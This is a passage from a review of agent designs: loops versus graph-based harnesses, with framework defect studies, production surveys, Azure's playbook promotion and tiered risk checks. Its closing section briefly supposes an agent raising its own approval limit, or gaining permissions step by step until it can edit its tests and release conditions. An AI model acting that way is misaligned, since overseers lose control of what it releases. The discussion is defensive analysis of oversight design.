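*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that build and analyse computer models of beams, frames and other structures. On 50 standard tasks with nine language models, the average success rate rose from 22.0% in a general mode to 82.9% in a specialised one. Both modes use a ReAct-style loop, so this gain doesn't come from replacing a loop with a graph.

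The specialised mode gives the model guidance for particular types of structure, clearer requirements for each result and more help with checking. Qin and colleagues note that these features changed together, so their separate effects are unknown. The general mode produced a structural model in 87.0% of runs, but the structural model matched the required structure in only 25.0%. Checking only whether a file existed would have missed most of the failures.

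The team then replaced StructureClaw's own loop with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, and kept the same engineering tools and language model, GLM-5.2. In the specialised mode, OpenClaw succeeded in 96.7% of runs and StructureClaw in 97.3%, a difference of one run in 150. In the general mode, both succeeded in 36.7%. The choice of loop therefore had almost no effect on success. With either loop, the specialised mode's guidance and checks added about 60 percentage points.

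The loop did affect speed. In the specialised mode, OpenClaw took 381.5 seconds per task, compared with 196.0 for StructureClaw. OpenClaw also had a lower success rate on tasks that began with an image or a technical drawing, at 59.3% compared with 64.0%.

### Storing decisions as a graph

*HarnessMinusMinus* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the loop but turns some of its decisions into a graph. After writing a program, a coding model can often already specify its next two actions, which are to compile the program and then test it. An ordinary loop calls the model again before each action. HarnessMinusMinus stores the actions as nodes, with their exact inputs and a guard, such as "compilation succeeded". If the guard passes, the software runs the action without another model call. Otherwise the model takes over.

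For every call it skips, the software records which graph and node supplied the action, the exact inputs and the result. An auditor can therefore match each of these actions to its plan, which an ordinary loop's log does not allow. However, the model can store an action only when every input is known. KAIJU's plan can refer to a price that a later lookup will find, but HarnessMinusMinus cannot store a refund until the amount is known.

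On 98 programming tasks, DeepSeek's coding agent used 88% fewer tokens with HarnessMinusMinus, and its success rate rose from 71.4% to 85.7%. Codex used 30% fewer tokens with no change in its success rate. But in the Codex test, stored decisions replaced only 18 of more than 500 model calls, so most of that reduction must have come from other changes, such as shorter contexts.

An ablation on 257 tasks from MBPP, another programming benchmark, shows the effect of the stored decisions more clearly.

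| Version | Success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Writes graphs but does not run them | 95.33% | 16,190 |
| Runs one stored action, then discards the graph | 93.00% | 18,030 |
| Runs stored actions but still calls the model each time | 93.39% | 16,370 |
| Complete version | 93.77% | 13,170 |

Running the graphs saved 19% of the tokens but led to four fewer solved tasks. The version that used each graph only once took more tokens than the version that never ran them, because writing a graph takes tokens and skipping one call may not save as many.

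On GAIA2, which tests general assistants, stored decisions accounted for only 146 actions across 480 scenarios, or 1.4% of the total. This fits the method's limits, since there are few complete decisions to store when each result determines the next step. Coding has more predictable sequences, such as compile and test.

### Wei's proposed experiment

Most of these studies change several things at once. Wei proposes a seven-group experiment that adds the parts of Graph Harness in stages, using the same model, tools and budget throughout. Nobody has yet carried out this experiment, which would need 3,500 runs, with 50 tasks and ten runs per task in each group.

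| Group | Design | Response to failure |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | Loop with planning prompts and self-review | Replans within the loop |
| G1 | Minimal loop | Continues in the same context |
| G2 | Loop with a separate planner | Continues or replans |
| G3 | Loop that software keeps to the plan (the scaffold) | Recovery within the scaffold |
| G4 | Fixed graph that can run several steps at once | Retries only |
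| G5 | Same graph | Retries and patches |
| G6 | Same graph | Retries, patches and replans |

Each gain is the difference between neighbouring groups: planning is G2 − G1, scaffolding is G3 − G2, graph structure is G4 − G3, patching is G5 − G4, and replanning is G6 − G5. These gains add up to G6 − G1, but G6 − G0 matters most to a developer because G0 is a good loop and therefore harder to beat than the minimal loop in G1.

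Two of the rows make more than one change, although Wei writes that each row adds exactly one feature. G2 adds both a planner and replanning. G4 replaces the scaffold with a graph, allows several steps to run at once and changes how the system recovers. If G4 did better than G3, nobody could tell which of these changes was responsible.

The existing studies isolate few of Wei's five gains.

| Gain | Closest evidence | What remains mixed together |
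|---|---|---|
| Planning | Plan-and-Act scored below the loop in all four of Li and colleagues' comparisons | Plan-and-Act also replans |
| Scaffolding | CodeScribe kept to its limits and cost less than the Claude Code loop | The two programs also manage tools and context differently |
| Graph structure | KAIJU's nReflect mode was faster than a loop on three of four query types | KAIJU also adds planning, reviews and a smaller model |
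| Patching | None | KAIJU can repair failed steps, but no test turned this off |
| Replanning | Plan-and-Act scored above the fixed plan in three of four comparisons | The methods may differ in other ways, and neither runs a fixed graph |

STAGE's test of free jumps between steps comes closer to isolating a scaffold, but people had reviewed its graphs. The clearest comparisons in the newer studies are of factors that Wei's groups don't vary. Qin and colleagues distinguish the effect of the loop from that of the tools and guidance around it, and Jiang and colleagues distinguish the effect of storing a decision from that of acting on it.

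Two more groups between G3 and G4 would fix the largest problem. One would run the fixed graph one step at a time with G3's recovery rules, and the other would keep those rules but run several steps at once. The experiment would grow to 4,500 runs, but it could then show whether a graph helps because it enforces the right order or because it runs steps in parallel. The shop would then know whether it needs a graph for a refund with only two short lookups to run in parallel.

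## What defect records and engineering effort show

Even if a graph would improve the shop's refunds, someone has to build and maintain it. Wei rates loops high on implementability and graphs low, and estimates how much code each would need, but has not built the graph software. Defect records and developers' discussions cover software that people use, although nobody collected them to compare loops with graphs.

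### How much code a graph needs

Wei estimates that a minimal Graph Harness would take 3,300 to 6,500 lines of code, and a simple loop 300 to 500.

| Component of Graph Harness | What it does | Estimated lines |
|---|---|---|
| Plan checker | Looks for cycles, unreachable steps and inconsistent joins | 1,000–2,000 |
| Scheduler | Starts ready steps and respects limits on model calls | 800–1,500 |
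| Recovery engine | Enforces the order of retry, patch and replan | 600–1,200 |
| Saved state | Keeps a log and restores a run after a crash | 500–1,000 |
| Output checks | Tests each result against its contract | 400–800 |

Wei derived these figures from similar systems and says they should be checked against a real implementation. They leave out tests, documentation and the code that connects to a model. They also leave out the planner, although the whole design depends on it.

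By these numbers, the graph needs 7 to 22 times as much code as the loop. But the shop would want saved state, recovery rules and output checks with either design, and Wei's figures for those add up to 1,500–3,000 lines. A loop that included them would take 1,800–3,500 lines, and the graph would be less than twice as large.

Production agents are far larger than either estimate. The eleven that Barbaste and colleagues studied, all of them loops, contain about four million lines of code in total, or about 360,000 each on average. Even 6,500 lines would be less than 2% of that average. Scheduling code is therefore unlikely to account for most of the effort of building an agent.

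Most teams wouldn't write a scheduler, because they can use a framework that has one. They would then have to learn the framework, work around its faults and keep their own graph correct.

### Defects in frameworks

Zhu and colleagues collected 15,822 GitHub issues from AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain, LangGraph and MetaGPT, dated January 2023 to March 2026. Five experts kept 5,669 bug reports and 809 feature requests and classified each one. To compare causes and symptoms with those in older machine-learning software, the team took 250 reports from each framework except MetaGPT, which had too few.

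Misconfiguration was the most common cause in this sample, at 18.9%. Serialization errors caused 10.6%. Serialization turns data into a form that a program can store or send, and it matters most in systems that pause and resume. For example, the shop's software might save a refund case while it waits for staff, then load the amount as the text "180" instead of a number. The comparison with the €100 limit may then fail or give the wrong answer.

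Zhu and colleagues found that 76% of the sampled bugs caused incorrect behaviour, mainly wrong or missing results, and only 5.5% caused crashes, so a team that monitored only for crashes would miss most of the bugs.

Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, studied 409 fixed bugs from the same frameworks, but with SmolAgents in place of MetaGPT. They read each bug report together with its fix. Orchestration code, which defines and coordinates agents and workflows, contained 82 of the bugs (20%). Only the code that deals with models had more, with 101 (25%).

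Bugs in orchestration code can have causes other than faulty coordination. Of the 82 bugs in this code, 50 had causes that are not specific to agents, such as ordinary programming mistakes. Zhang and colleagues attributed only 16 of all 409 bugs (3.9%) to incorrect rules for routing, stopping or coordinating work. In one, AutoGen lost track of a workflow with several cycles and stopped before any agent could act.

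State also caused problems. AutoGen's graph runner kept data from one run, which made the next run fail. But serialization faults accounted for only nine bugs (2.2%), a much smaller share than in Zhu and colleagues' sample.

The two studies differ even more on crashes, which account for 5.5% of bugs in one and 54% in the other. Zhang and colleagues counted every case in which the software raised an error, while Zhu and colleagues counted only failures to start, unexpected stops and the loss of core functions. One study also used only fixed bugs, while the other included unfixed ones. The percentages therefore depend heavily on how each team selected and labelled its bugs. Both sets of records show that orchestration and saved state cause defects, but they are not the main source of defects in either set.

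### Defects in the agents themselves

Developers also make mistakes in the agents they build on these frameworks. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 4,341 posts and code snippets and kept 1,268 that described bugs in agents. These came from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the Hugging Face forums. The agents used seven frameworks or custom code.

Incorrect control flow, where the developer had written the logic but got it wrong, caused 14.4% of the bugs from Stack Overflow and 34.4% of those from GitHub. For example, a condition might test the wrong variable, as it would if the shop's developer compared the shipping fee, instead of the price, with the €100 limit. Missing control flow caused another 8.7% of the Stack Overflow bugs and 6.5% of the GitHub bugs.

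Structure can introduce mistakes like these because a developer who writes the branches can get them wrong. But bug records make structure look worse than it is, because they include errors that it introduces and omit many that it prevents. If the model in a loop skips the approval, the shop has the same unapproved refund, but there may be no bug report because the software did what its developer wrote.

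Islam and colleagues list endless loops as the effect of only 0.9% of the Stack Overflow bugs and 0.5% of the GitHub bugs. These figures give little support to Wei's emphasis on unlimited recovery, although step limits may stop many loops before anyone reports them.

### Whether graph frameworks have more defects

A framework with more users will receive more reports, so raw counts can't show which design is more reliable. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides two rough measures of each framework's use from July 2025, the number of code repositories that depend on it and its GitHub stars. The rates below combine these measures with Zhu and colleagues' issue counts.

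| Framework | Issues of all kinds | Issues per 1,000 dependent repositories | Issues per 1,000 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 9,019 | 33 | 76 |
| LangGraph | 1,184 | 35 | 57 |
| CrewAI | 1,770 | 103 | 44 |
| AutoGen | 2,942 | 754 | 57 |
| MetaGPT | 907 | 7,622 | 15 |

MetaGPT has the highest rate by one measure and the lowest by the other. LangGraph, the framework most clearly designed around graphs, doesn't stand out on either. The rates include questions and feature requests as well as bugs, and the issue counts run eight months later than the usage figures. AutoGen has split into several packages, so the count of projects that depend on it may be too low.

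None of these studies adjusts for the size of each framework's code, so better counts of users would not solve the problem. LangGraph also uses components from LangChain, so a fault in one can appear in the other's records, which is why Zhang and colleagues combine the two in their results. Their data include 17 LangGraph bugs and 81 from SmolAgents, a simpler framework, but they wanted to classify bugs rather than estimate how common they are. They kept only fixed bugs that they could link to a code change, so a project that labels and links its fixes carefully would seem to have more bugs.

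These data suggest that different frameworks have similar kinds of defects. Zhang and colleagues compared the mix of defect causes between frameworks on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), and every pair scored between 0.80 and 0.88. But treating LangChain and LangGraph as one framework may hide a difference between them. The data also don't show whether graph frameworks have more defects than simple ones.

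The team also searched other frameworks for counterparts to 35 bugs and found them for 16, but it had chosen the bugs partly because they involved features the frameworks share. In one case, AutoGen lost details of tool calls, and LangChain lost them when it saved a conversation. A loop that saves conversations could have this fault too.

### Requests for more expressive orchestration

Feature requests show where developers find a framework too limited. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the largest group, about 150 of 809 requests (18.5%), was for more expressive orchestration. Requests for easier development and deployment made up 16.8%, and requests to support more models 15.7%.

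The orchestration requests covered conditional branches, dynamic routing and the coordination of long tasks. They mix the two meanings of expressiveness, since a conditional branch is part of a plan's structure and dynamic routing helps a system adapt during a run. The count therefore can't show which kind of expressiveness developers want more.

This evidence shows that existing frameworks don't yet represent everything their users need, but it is weaker evidence about developers in general. Someone who finds a framework too complicated may leave it and write a loop instead, and so would not appear among the requests for simpler orchestration.

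### Choosing a framework and keeping it working

According to the abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper, more than 80% of developers have difficulty finding the framework that best fits their needs. The paper describes no survey that could have produced this figure. It analyses 1,575 GitHub projects and thousands of online discussions, and people who ask for help online are more likely than others to have had difficulty. The claim may be true, but the paper does not support citing it as a measured result.

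Some of the paper's other figures are also doubtful. In one place it attributes 25.6% of problems to agents that don't stop properly, but in another it gives 21.6%. GPT-4 summarised the discussions, and the team checked 500 of the 8,710 summaries by hand.

The paper's examples of maintenance problems are more useful. AutoGen 0.4 introduced an architecture incompatible with version 0.2, so developers had to change existing agents. LangGraph and LangChain's core package have sometimes required conflicting versions of other software. Wang and colleagues found that 96% of the most popular projects combined two or more frameworks, which creates more chances for such conflicts.

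Islam and colleagues found separate evidence of this burden. Conflicting or missing software packages caused 14.1% of the bugs they studied from Stack Overflow and 13.0% of those from GitHub. The LlamaIndex framework released more than 140 versions in 2024. A team that pins the version of every package can avoid unexpected changes, but must then decide when to upgrade.

Writing the agent loop directly avoids much of this maintenance work. According to *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 17 of 20 teams with deployed agents had built their own systems instead of using a framework, partly because the core loop is easy to write. These teams may still have structured their agents, since ordinary code can also set the order of steps in advance.

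Expert opinion on LangGraph is divided. *Agentic Framework Solutions*, an online guide, reports that the technology consultancy Thoughtworks downgraded LangGraph from "Adopt" to "Trial" in April 2026. Thoughtworks reportedly found that simpler designs are often leaner and easier to debug. The guide still recommends adopting LangGraph because many companies use it and it handles long workflows with saved state well.

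### Writing a graph and keeping it current

Even a perfect framework doesn't include the shop's graph, so someone has to identify the steps, find their dependencies, choose the joins and define what counts as a valid result. Wei calls this the cold start problem and expects the effort to be worthwhile when many runs can share a graph, as thousands of refund cases could. For a one-off investigation, all of that work would go into a single run.

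Wei also predicts that a graph will cost more than a loop on tasks of one to three steps without improving success enough to justify the extra cost. If that is right, the shop could send questions about opening hours to a loop and use the graph only for refunds.

Review also takes time. Luo and colleagues did not measure the work of writing and reviewing STAGE's graphs, so we can't tell from STAGE's large gains whether the graphs were worth building.

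Policy changes require further work. Suppose the shop lowers its approval limit from €100 to €50. If the policy is in a prompt, someone edits one sentence, whereas in a graph they change the condition on a branch, then review and test the new version. If several nodes contain their own extracts from the policy, as in STAGE, someone must also find and update every extract that mentions the limit. Otherwise, customers may receive emails stating the old limit of €100 while the graph requires approval above €50.

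Cases already in progress are harder. An €80 refund may have passed the decision step but not been paid when the new limit takes effect. The shop can let the case finish under the old rule or send it back for approval. If old cases finish under the old rule, the software must run both rules until the last old case closes. That takes a day if staff approvals are the longest wait, but a month if customers have 30 days to return an item.

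A loop has this problem too. If the model read the policy file before someone changed it, the old limit remains in the context, and the model may follow either limit. The migration is less work only because nobody has to specify what should happen. For a rule about money, the shop would still need to set the new limit in the refund tool and decide which cases it covers.

### Graphs or ordinary code

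Some developers argue that most of this structure belongs in ordinary code. Fateev (2025), in *The fallacy of the graph*, recommends durable execution, in which an engine saves a program's progress as it runs. If the shop's server crashes while a refund waits for approval, the program resumes where it stopped, without looking up the order again. Developers can use normal conditions, loops and error handling.

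Temporal, which sells a durable execution service, published the essay, and it ends with an offer of $1,000 in credits. Fateev has worked on such systems for more than two decades but gives no data on defects or development time, so readers can judge the essay only by its arguments.

The strongest of them concerns undoing work. In Fateev's example, a program books a flight and then a hotel, each only if the customer needs it. After each booking, it adds the matching cancellation to a list. If a later step fails, the program runs the listed cancellations in reverse order. A graph with a separate path for every combination would grow quickly, since ten optional bookings can leave 2^10, or 1,024, different sets to cancel.

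However, a graph could replace all those paths with one node, "undo finished work", that reads the same list. Fateev would reply, correctly, that the real logic then sits in code inside the node. But a diagram can be useful without showing everything. The shop's compliance officer needs to see that approval comes before a large refund, but probably not how the system cancels a return label.

Neither form solves the hardest part of undoing work, which is knowing whether a step took effect. Suppose the hotel accepts the booking but its reply gets lost. The program in Fateev's example adds the hotel's cancellation only after the booking call succeeds, so it would cancel the flight and leave the room booked. A graph that recorded only successful steps would do the same. Both need a way to check what the hotel did, such as a unique key for each booking.

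Fateev also criticises how graphs pass data between steps. Many use a shared store that labels each entry with text, so a developer who writes "userId" in one node and "user_id" in another may not discover the mistake until the workflow runs. In ordinary code with declared types, an editor can often catch it before then. Fateev accepts that graph frameworks can reduce the problem by checking the data against a schema.

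Other complaints apply to only some graphs. Fateev points out that programmers have better tools for testing and reviewing Python than for workflows written in YAML, a text format for settings. But developers can write LangGraph graphs in Python and use many of those tools. Ordinary code also isn't always shorter, since Daunis's declarative language needed far fewer lines than the conventional program it was compared with.

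Fateev writes that in diagrams "the picture is a lie" because conditions and data changes are hidden inside the nodes, and argues that a trace of a finished run is more accurate. A trace helps an auditor, but it is available only after the refund has gone out, whereas the officer can read a graph or a short program beforehand.

Code can also leave important choices to the model. In another of Fateev's examples, a model returns a list of tools and the program runs them in that order. If the shop used this pattern and the model put "issue refund" before "ask staff", durable execution would reliably run the steps in the wrong order. The shop would still need to fix the order in code or add a check to the refund tool.

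Fateev accepts that a graph engine can also run on top of durable execution, but calls this clunky. For a team building something like Graph Harness, durable execution could replace much of the 500–1,000 lines that Wei sets aside for saved state. When the procedure changes, though, someone still has to decide where each case in progress belongs in the new program, even though the engine may have saved its position in the old one.

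### Code written by AI

Coding agents may have reduced the cost of building structured systems, but the evidence is indirect. In Dhruv and colleagues' experiment, agents translated and tested parts of a physics program for roughly $1 to $3 per file. At that price, a few thousand lines of scheduling code may no longer be a serious obstacle. But those agents had an existing program to copy and a benchmark to check against, and a new scheduler might have neither.

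An earlier study by Rahardja and colleagues, cited by Islam and colleagues, was much less encouraging. The best of three coding agents fixed 3.33% of issues in agent systems, compared with 32.0% in traditional software. This roughly tenfold difference suggests that agent systems were unusually hard to repair. The coding agents tested, such as Agentless and AutoCodeRover, are far behind current ones, so the 3.33% figure doesn't show what AI can do in late 2026. A new test would be needed to show whether agent systems are still this hard to repair.

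Islam and colleagues also built an agent to diagnose bugs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, it cost about $0.01 per post, but its diagnoses were unreliable without the solution. On Hugging Face posts, its labels matched a human's 39.4% of the time when it saw only the question, and 59.3% when it also saw the replies that contained the solution.

AI can draft both the graph and the software that runs it, as it did for STAGE. But generated workflows varied so much in Xu and colleagues' tests that people still need to review them.

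Easier drafting therefore shifts work to review. The shop could ask an agent for a new refund graph every time its policy changed, but the compliance officer would have to read each one. An automatic check that no large refund bypasses approval would shorten the review. The officer would still have to decide whether the graph implements the policy as intended, for example whether the €50 limit applies to each item or to the whole order.

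## What deployed systems and their builders show

*Measuring Agents in Production* is the broadest study of the design choices made by companies that use agents in daily work. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, both conducted between April and November 2025. Its main survey results come from the 86 respondents whose systems had reached production or a pilot phase.

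### How much freedom builders allow

In the survey, 68% of deployed agents run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run for fewer than five. Only 60 people answered this question, so sampling error alone could put the 68% figure between about 56% and 80%. Many respondents came from the researchers' own events and networks, so the sample may not represent builders in general.

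A system limited to five steps can still let the model choose all five, so a step limit is weak evidence of structure. The interviews are more informative. Sixteen of the 20 teams use workflows in which developers set the sequence of tasks. One system that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and the model has freedom only within each stage. One team allows unrestricted exploration, but only in an isolated environment where automated tests check the results.

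The teams limit autonomy because models plan the same task differently on different runs, errors increase with complexity, and long runs take time. Many also have no quick way to detect mistakes. Fifteen of the 20 teams work without a benchmark, and the insurance team may learn of an error only when a payment or approval goes wrong. When asked about their top priority in development, 38% of practitioners chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. Builders therefore seem to limit agents mainly to get dependable results, and much less to satisfy auditors.

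The research team describes this as a deliberate trade of capability for controllability. It is the best field evidence for Wei's trade-off, but it concerns run-time adaptation, not parallel structure. Some teams avoid part of the trade-off by restricting what an agent can change instead of the order of its steps. For example, one agent investigates faults and writes bug reports for engineers but cannot change the live system, so even a badly chosen step does little harm.

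### Whether runs have grown longer

Typical runs still seem short, but the longest have grown longer. The 68% figure may have changed since 2025, and nobody has repeated the survey's question to check.

The closest comparison is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. Novices' prompts typically led to about five actions and experts' to 12. The study excludes non-interactive use, where nobody is waiting to answer the agent and runs may be longer.

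Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code works in each turn before it stops. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly.

Figures from OpenAI are larger, but they measure the combined running time of agents, including those that run at the same time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, which could mean three agents working around the clock or dozens working briefly. Use outside OpenAI was much lower.

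People also give agents bigger tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that 25.6% of sampled individual users made at least one request in May 2026 that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. These estimates describe the size of the request, not how long the agent worked alone. Very long runs are possible, though. *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026) describes an experiment in which Codex spent about 25 hours building a design tool without interruption.

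The number of steps also depends on where counting starts. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) reports about 3,000 tool calls in 27 sessions at one company, or roughly 110 per session. An employee directed the agent throughout, so it must have made fewer calls than that between interventions.

Two other changes make the old step limits less informative. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) found that tools that can make changes, not just read, rose from 27% to 65% of agent-tool downloads over 16 months, so ten steps can do more damage than before. Automatic checks have also replaced step-by-step approval as the default on several plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts.

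### How Azure turns agent runs into fixed workflows

*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft Azure Networking that handles tens of thousands of network incidents a month. An agent investigates new kinds of incident, and the system gradually turns the procedures that work into fixed ones, which Malik calls playbooks. The system keeps whole procedures for future incidents, whereas HarnessMinusMinus stores a model's next few decisions.

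| Type of run | What the model does | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-led (Type 3) | Investigates within set limits; people approve changes | 10,000–50,000 |
| Hybrid (Type 2) | Interprets information at certain steps of a fixed sequence | 1,000–5,000 |
| Deterministic (Type 1) | Nothing | 0 |

Suppose a link between two switches starts losing data because an optical part is failing. No playbook exists, so the agent takes over. It reads the error counts at both ends, checks for planned maintenance and proposes moving traffic to another link. It can read data freely, but an engineer must approve the move.

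If the fix works, software extracts the tool calls, the conditions the agent acted on, and the dependencies between steps from the record. It replaces the names of the two switches with blanks and marks the engineer's approval as a required step. The agent can use this template the next time a link fails.

The playbook can become a hybrid after at least ten successful runs. At least 90% of runs must have followed the same sequence of actions, with no safety violations and no recent human override. The playbook must also pass automatically generated tests based on the successful runs. Once it becomes a hybrid, its steps are fixed, and the model only reads the switch's output and decides whether it indicates a failing part or heavy traffic.

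A rule such as "more than 1,000 errors a minute means a failing part" can replace the model after at least 50 successful hybrid runs. The model's classifications must have been at least 99% consistent, and the rule must cover every variation seen so far. The playbook must also pass all its tests without the model, and a person must review the rule. The rule then runs in milliseconds.

Malik reports that one such playbook broke when an update to a device's firmware (its built-in software) changed the format of a command's output. The code that read the output failed, so the system automatically returned the playbook to hybrid, where the model could read the new format. After a series of clean runs, the playbook became deterministic again.

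In the example of the failing link, the update might move the error count from the third column to the fourth. If the third column now contains text, the code fails and the system detects the failure. But if it contains another number, the playbook may use that number and produce the wrong diagnosis. The system demotes a playbook after a failed run, a safety violation or a failed test, and this mistake might cause none of them. Tests based on old records would still pass, because those records use the old format.

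The thresholds are also less demanding than they look. A playbook with a 10% chance of a safety violation on each run still has a 35% chance of completing ten runs without one. A fault that appears in 2% of runs has a 36% chance of not appearing in 50 runs. Malik accepts that the system may promote a playbook too early and relies on demotion and human review to limit the harm.

### Whether safety and cost improve together

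Over eight months, deterministic runs rose from zero to about 45% of the total. Hybrid runs made up about 30% and agent-led runs 25%. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled.

The change in the mix of runs could explain the whole saving. By Malik's figures, a hybrid run uses about a tenth as many tokens as an agent-led one, so the new mix would need 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.28 of the original tokens per incident, a reduction of 72%. An influx of easy incidents can't fully explain the change in mix. If each incident takes one run, then for every 100 agent-led runs at launch there were later only about 50, even though the total number of runs grew to 200.

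Malik also claims that each promotion preserves or improves safety. The main evidence is a list of design properties. All three types keep a full record, and reproducibility rises from about 50% to 90% and then 100%. This is a good argument that the system becomes more predictable and easier to verify, but it doesn't show that the system does less harm, because a wrong rule repeats the same error every time it runs.

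Promotion from agent-led to hybrid may remove a safeguard. Malik lists human approval as the main control on agent-led runs, checks on the form of each action as the control on hybrid runs, and the fixed logic itself as the control on deterministic runs. But the conditions for becoming hybrid don't include a human review. Later, an engineer reviews the rule once instead of approving each change. The shop's compliance officer likewise approves one graph for thousands of refunds. A single review works well if it is careful and the circumstances stay the same.

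Fewer than 5% of the system's repairs were reportedly false positives, and none had an effect that customers could see. Malik says this rate "stayed" below 5%, which suggests that safety held steady rather than improved while costs fell.

Malik acknowledges that the results come from one organisation without a controlled comparison. Better models, better tools or more experienced staff could have contributed to them during the same eight months. The system also promotes only playbooks that have already succeeded many times, so they should fail less often than the remaining agent-led runs even if promotion does nothing for safety. Microsoft could test whether promotion reduces errors by still sending a random share of familiar incidents to the agent and comparing the error rates.

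Fixed code plausibly makes recurring incidents both cheaper and more predictable to handle, since it needs no tokens and follows the same steps each time. It can't adapt, so the system brings the model back when a playbook fails. Azure still gives up adaptability for lower cost and more predictability, but it can make that choice separately for each kind of incident and reverse it later.

### A workflow that an agent writes once

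*Separating Intelligence from Execution* (Parmar, 2026) fixes the procedure much earlier. The task is to copy an inventory of a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that share the work of running programs) into a database. An agent explores the available tools once and writes a workflow file, which an engine then runs as often as needed without calling a model.

The engine completed the 67-step workflow in about 42 seconds, making more than 2,000 tool calls. Parmar compares this with an agent that makes every call itself, but does not report running such an agent.

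| Measure | Engine | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time per run | 42 seconds (measured) | 30–60 minutes (estimated) |
| Tokens per run | 150 (estimated) | 1.25 million (estimated) |
| Tokens to write the workflow | 54,000 (estimated) | None |

The claim that the engine is 40 to 80 times faster is uncertain. Parmar assumes that each model call takes one to five seconds and bases the token estimate on about 2,041 calls, which would take between 34 minutes and nearly three hours. But in the introduction, Parmar puts the task at 60 to 100 or more calls, and 100 calls would take less than nine minutes. A capable agent could also write a short script that loops over the cluster instead of requesting each item separately. The token estimate also rises to 1.32 million in an appendix that counts more types of resource.

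The engine could still save tokens compared with a much more efficient agent. If that agent needed only 10,000 tokens per run, the workflow would break even on total tokens by the sixth run, which would take less than a day for an inventory that updates every hour.

The engine is also small, at about 1,250 lines of code, compared with Wei's estimate of at least 3,300 for Graph Harness. This is partly because the engine's language has loops and parallel branches but no conditions. It can't express the rule that only refunds above €100 need approval, so the shop would have to put that rule in the refund tool or return the decision to an agent. The engine can also skip a failed step and continue. That is reasonable for an inventory, where one missing item does little harm, but dangerous if the failed step is the approval.

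### More checks for riskier tasks

The shop's €100 limit is a simple way to match the amount of checking to the risk. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Autonomy*, do this more systematically on their platform for businesses with several brands and locations. Each task starts in one of three tiers:

- In the Light tier, a model proposes actions, and a gateway written in ordinary code checks and runs them.
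- The Standard tier adds a separate model call that reviews the plan before it runs.
- The Full tier also checks the result and tries to repair failures.

In every tier the gateway checks the user's permissions, blocks duplicate actions and stops for human approval if an action seems risky. A task can move to a higher tier during a run, for example if a supposedly simple query turns out to require a change. The model doing the work can't move it back down.

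The starting tier depends on a risk score:

R = 0.35 × type of operation + 0.25 × number of objects + 0.25 × crosses a boundary + 0.15 × recent failure rate

Each factor ranges from 0 to 1. A boundary might separate two brands. A task goes to Light if it changes nothing, has a narrow scope and scores at most 0.25. Any other task goes to Standard if it scores at most 0.60 or changes anything, and to Full otherwise.

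This rule appears to be mistaken. Every task that changes something meets the condition for Standard, however high its score, so only read-only tasks could start in Full. Pan and Hou intend Full for large changes and work across several brands. Removing "or changes anything" would fix the rule. A change to many records across several brands would then score at least 0.745 and go to Full, while a small change would still go to Standard.

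The team compared several designs on 537 tasks from four weeks of use.

| Design | Tasks completed | Risky operations without review | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent without these checks | 62.4% | 12.8% | 18.5 s | $0.042 |
| Full checks on every task | 85.2% | 0.6% | 42.1 s | $0.098 |
| Tiers without the plan reviewer | 79.3% | 6.3% | 20.8 s | $0.039 |
| All three tiers | 88.9% | 0.5% | 22.4 s | $0.041 |

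Tiered checks cost 58% less than full checks on every task, and the system completed slightly more tasks with them. Pan and Hou explain that heavy checking of simple tasks caused timeouts and needless interruptions. More control can therefore make a system less useful without making it noticeably safer.

However, the safety measure counts risky operations that nobody reviewed, so adding a reviewer improves the score even if the reviewer misses real problems. Fewer tasks were completed without the reviewer, which is better evidence that the reviews helped.

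Most of the remaining risk also seems to be in the Light tier. The rate of unreviewed risky operations was 1.2% in Light, 0.3% in Standard and zero in Full. Light handled 54.7% of tasks and has no plan reviewer, so its safety depends on sending the right tasks there. About 3.4% of all tasks started in the wrong tier.

### Who may change the rules

An agent that needs approval for refunds above €100 could get around that rule if it could raise the limit. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) separates acting within a software release pipeline, which tests new code and puts it into use, from changing the pipeline's rules. Writing a patch or rerunning a test is an action within the pipeline, while altering its approval gates changes the rules.

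None of the systems examined lets an agent change deployment policies or approval gates without human approval. An agent may find a fault, plan a repair and test it in a loop, but it typically submits the result as a proposed change for a person to accept. Safety comes from this process of testing and human approval, and none of the systems formally verifies the agent's behaviour.

An agent loop can be highly adaptive inside a pipeline that tightly controls what the loop can release. That control could weaken gradually if each new permission seems reasonable on its own. An agent might first be allowed to write patches, then to edit the tests that check them, and eventually to change the conditions for release.

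Barnes and colleagues reviewed representative examples rather than every system, and relied partly on vendors' documentation, which may be incomplete or promotional. Their finding is therefore more reliable evidence of how vendors present their products than of how every customer configures them.

### Tasks chosen to suit the design

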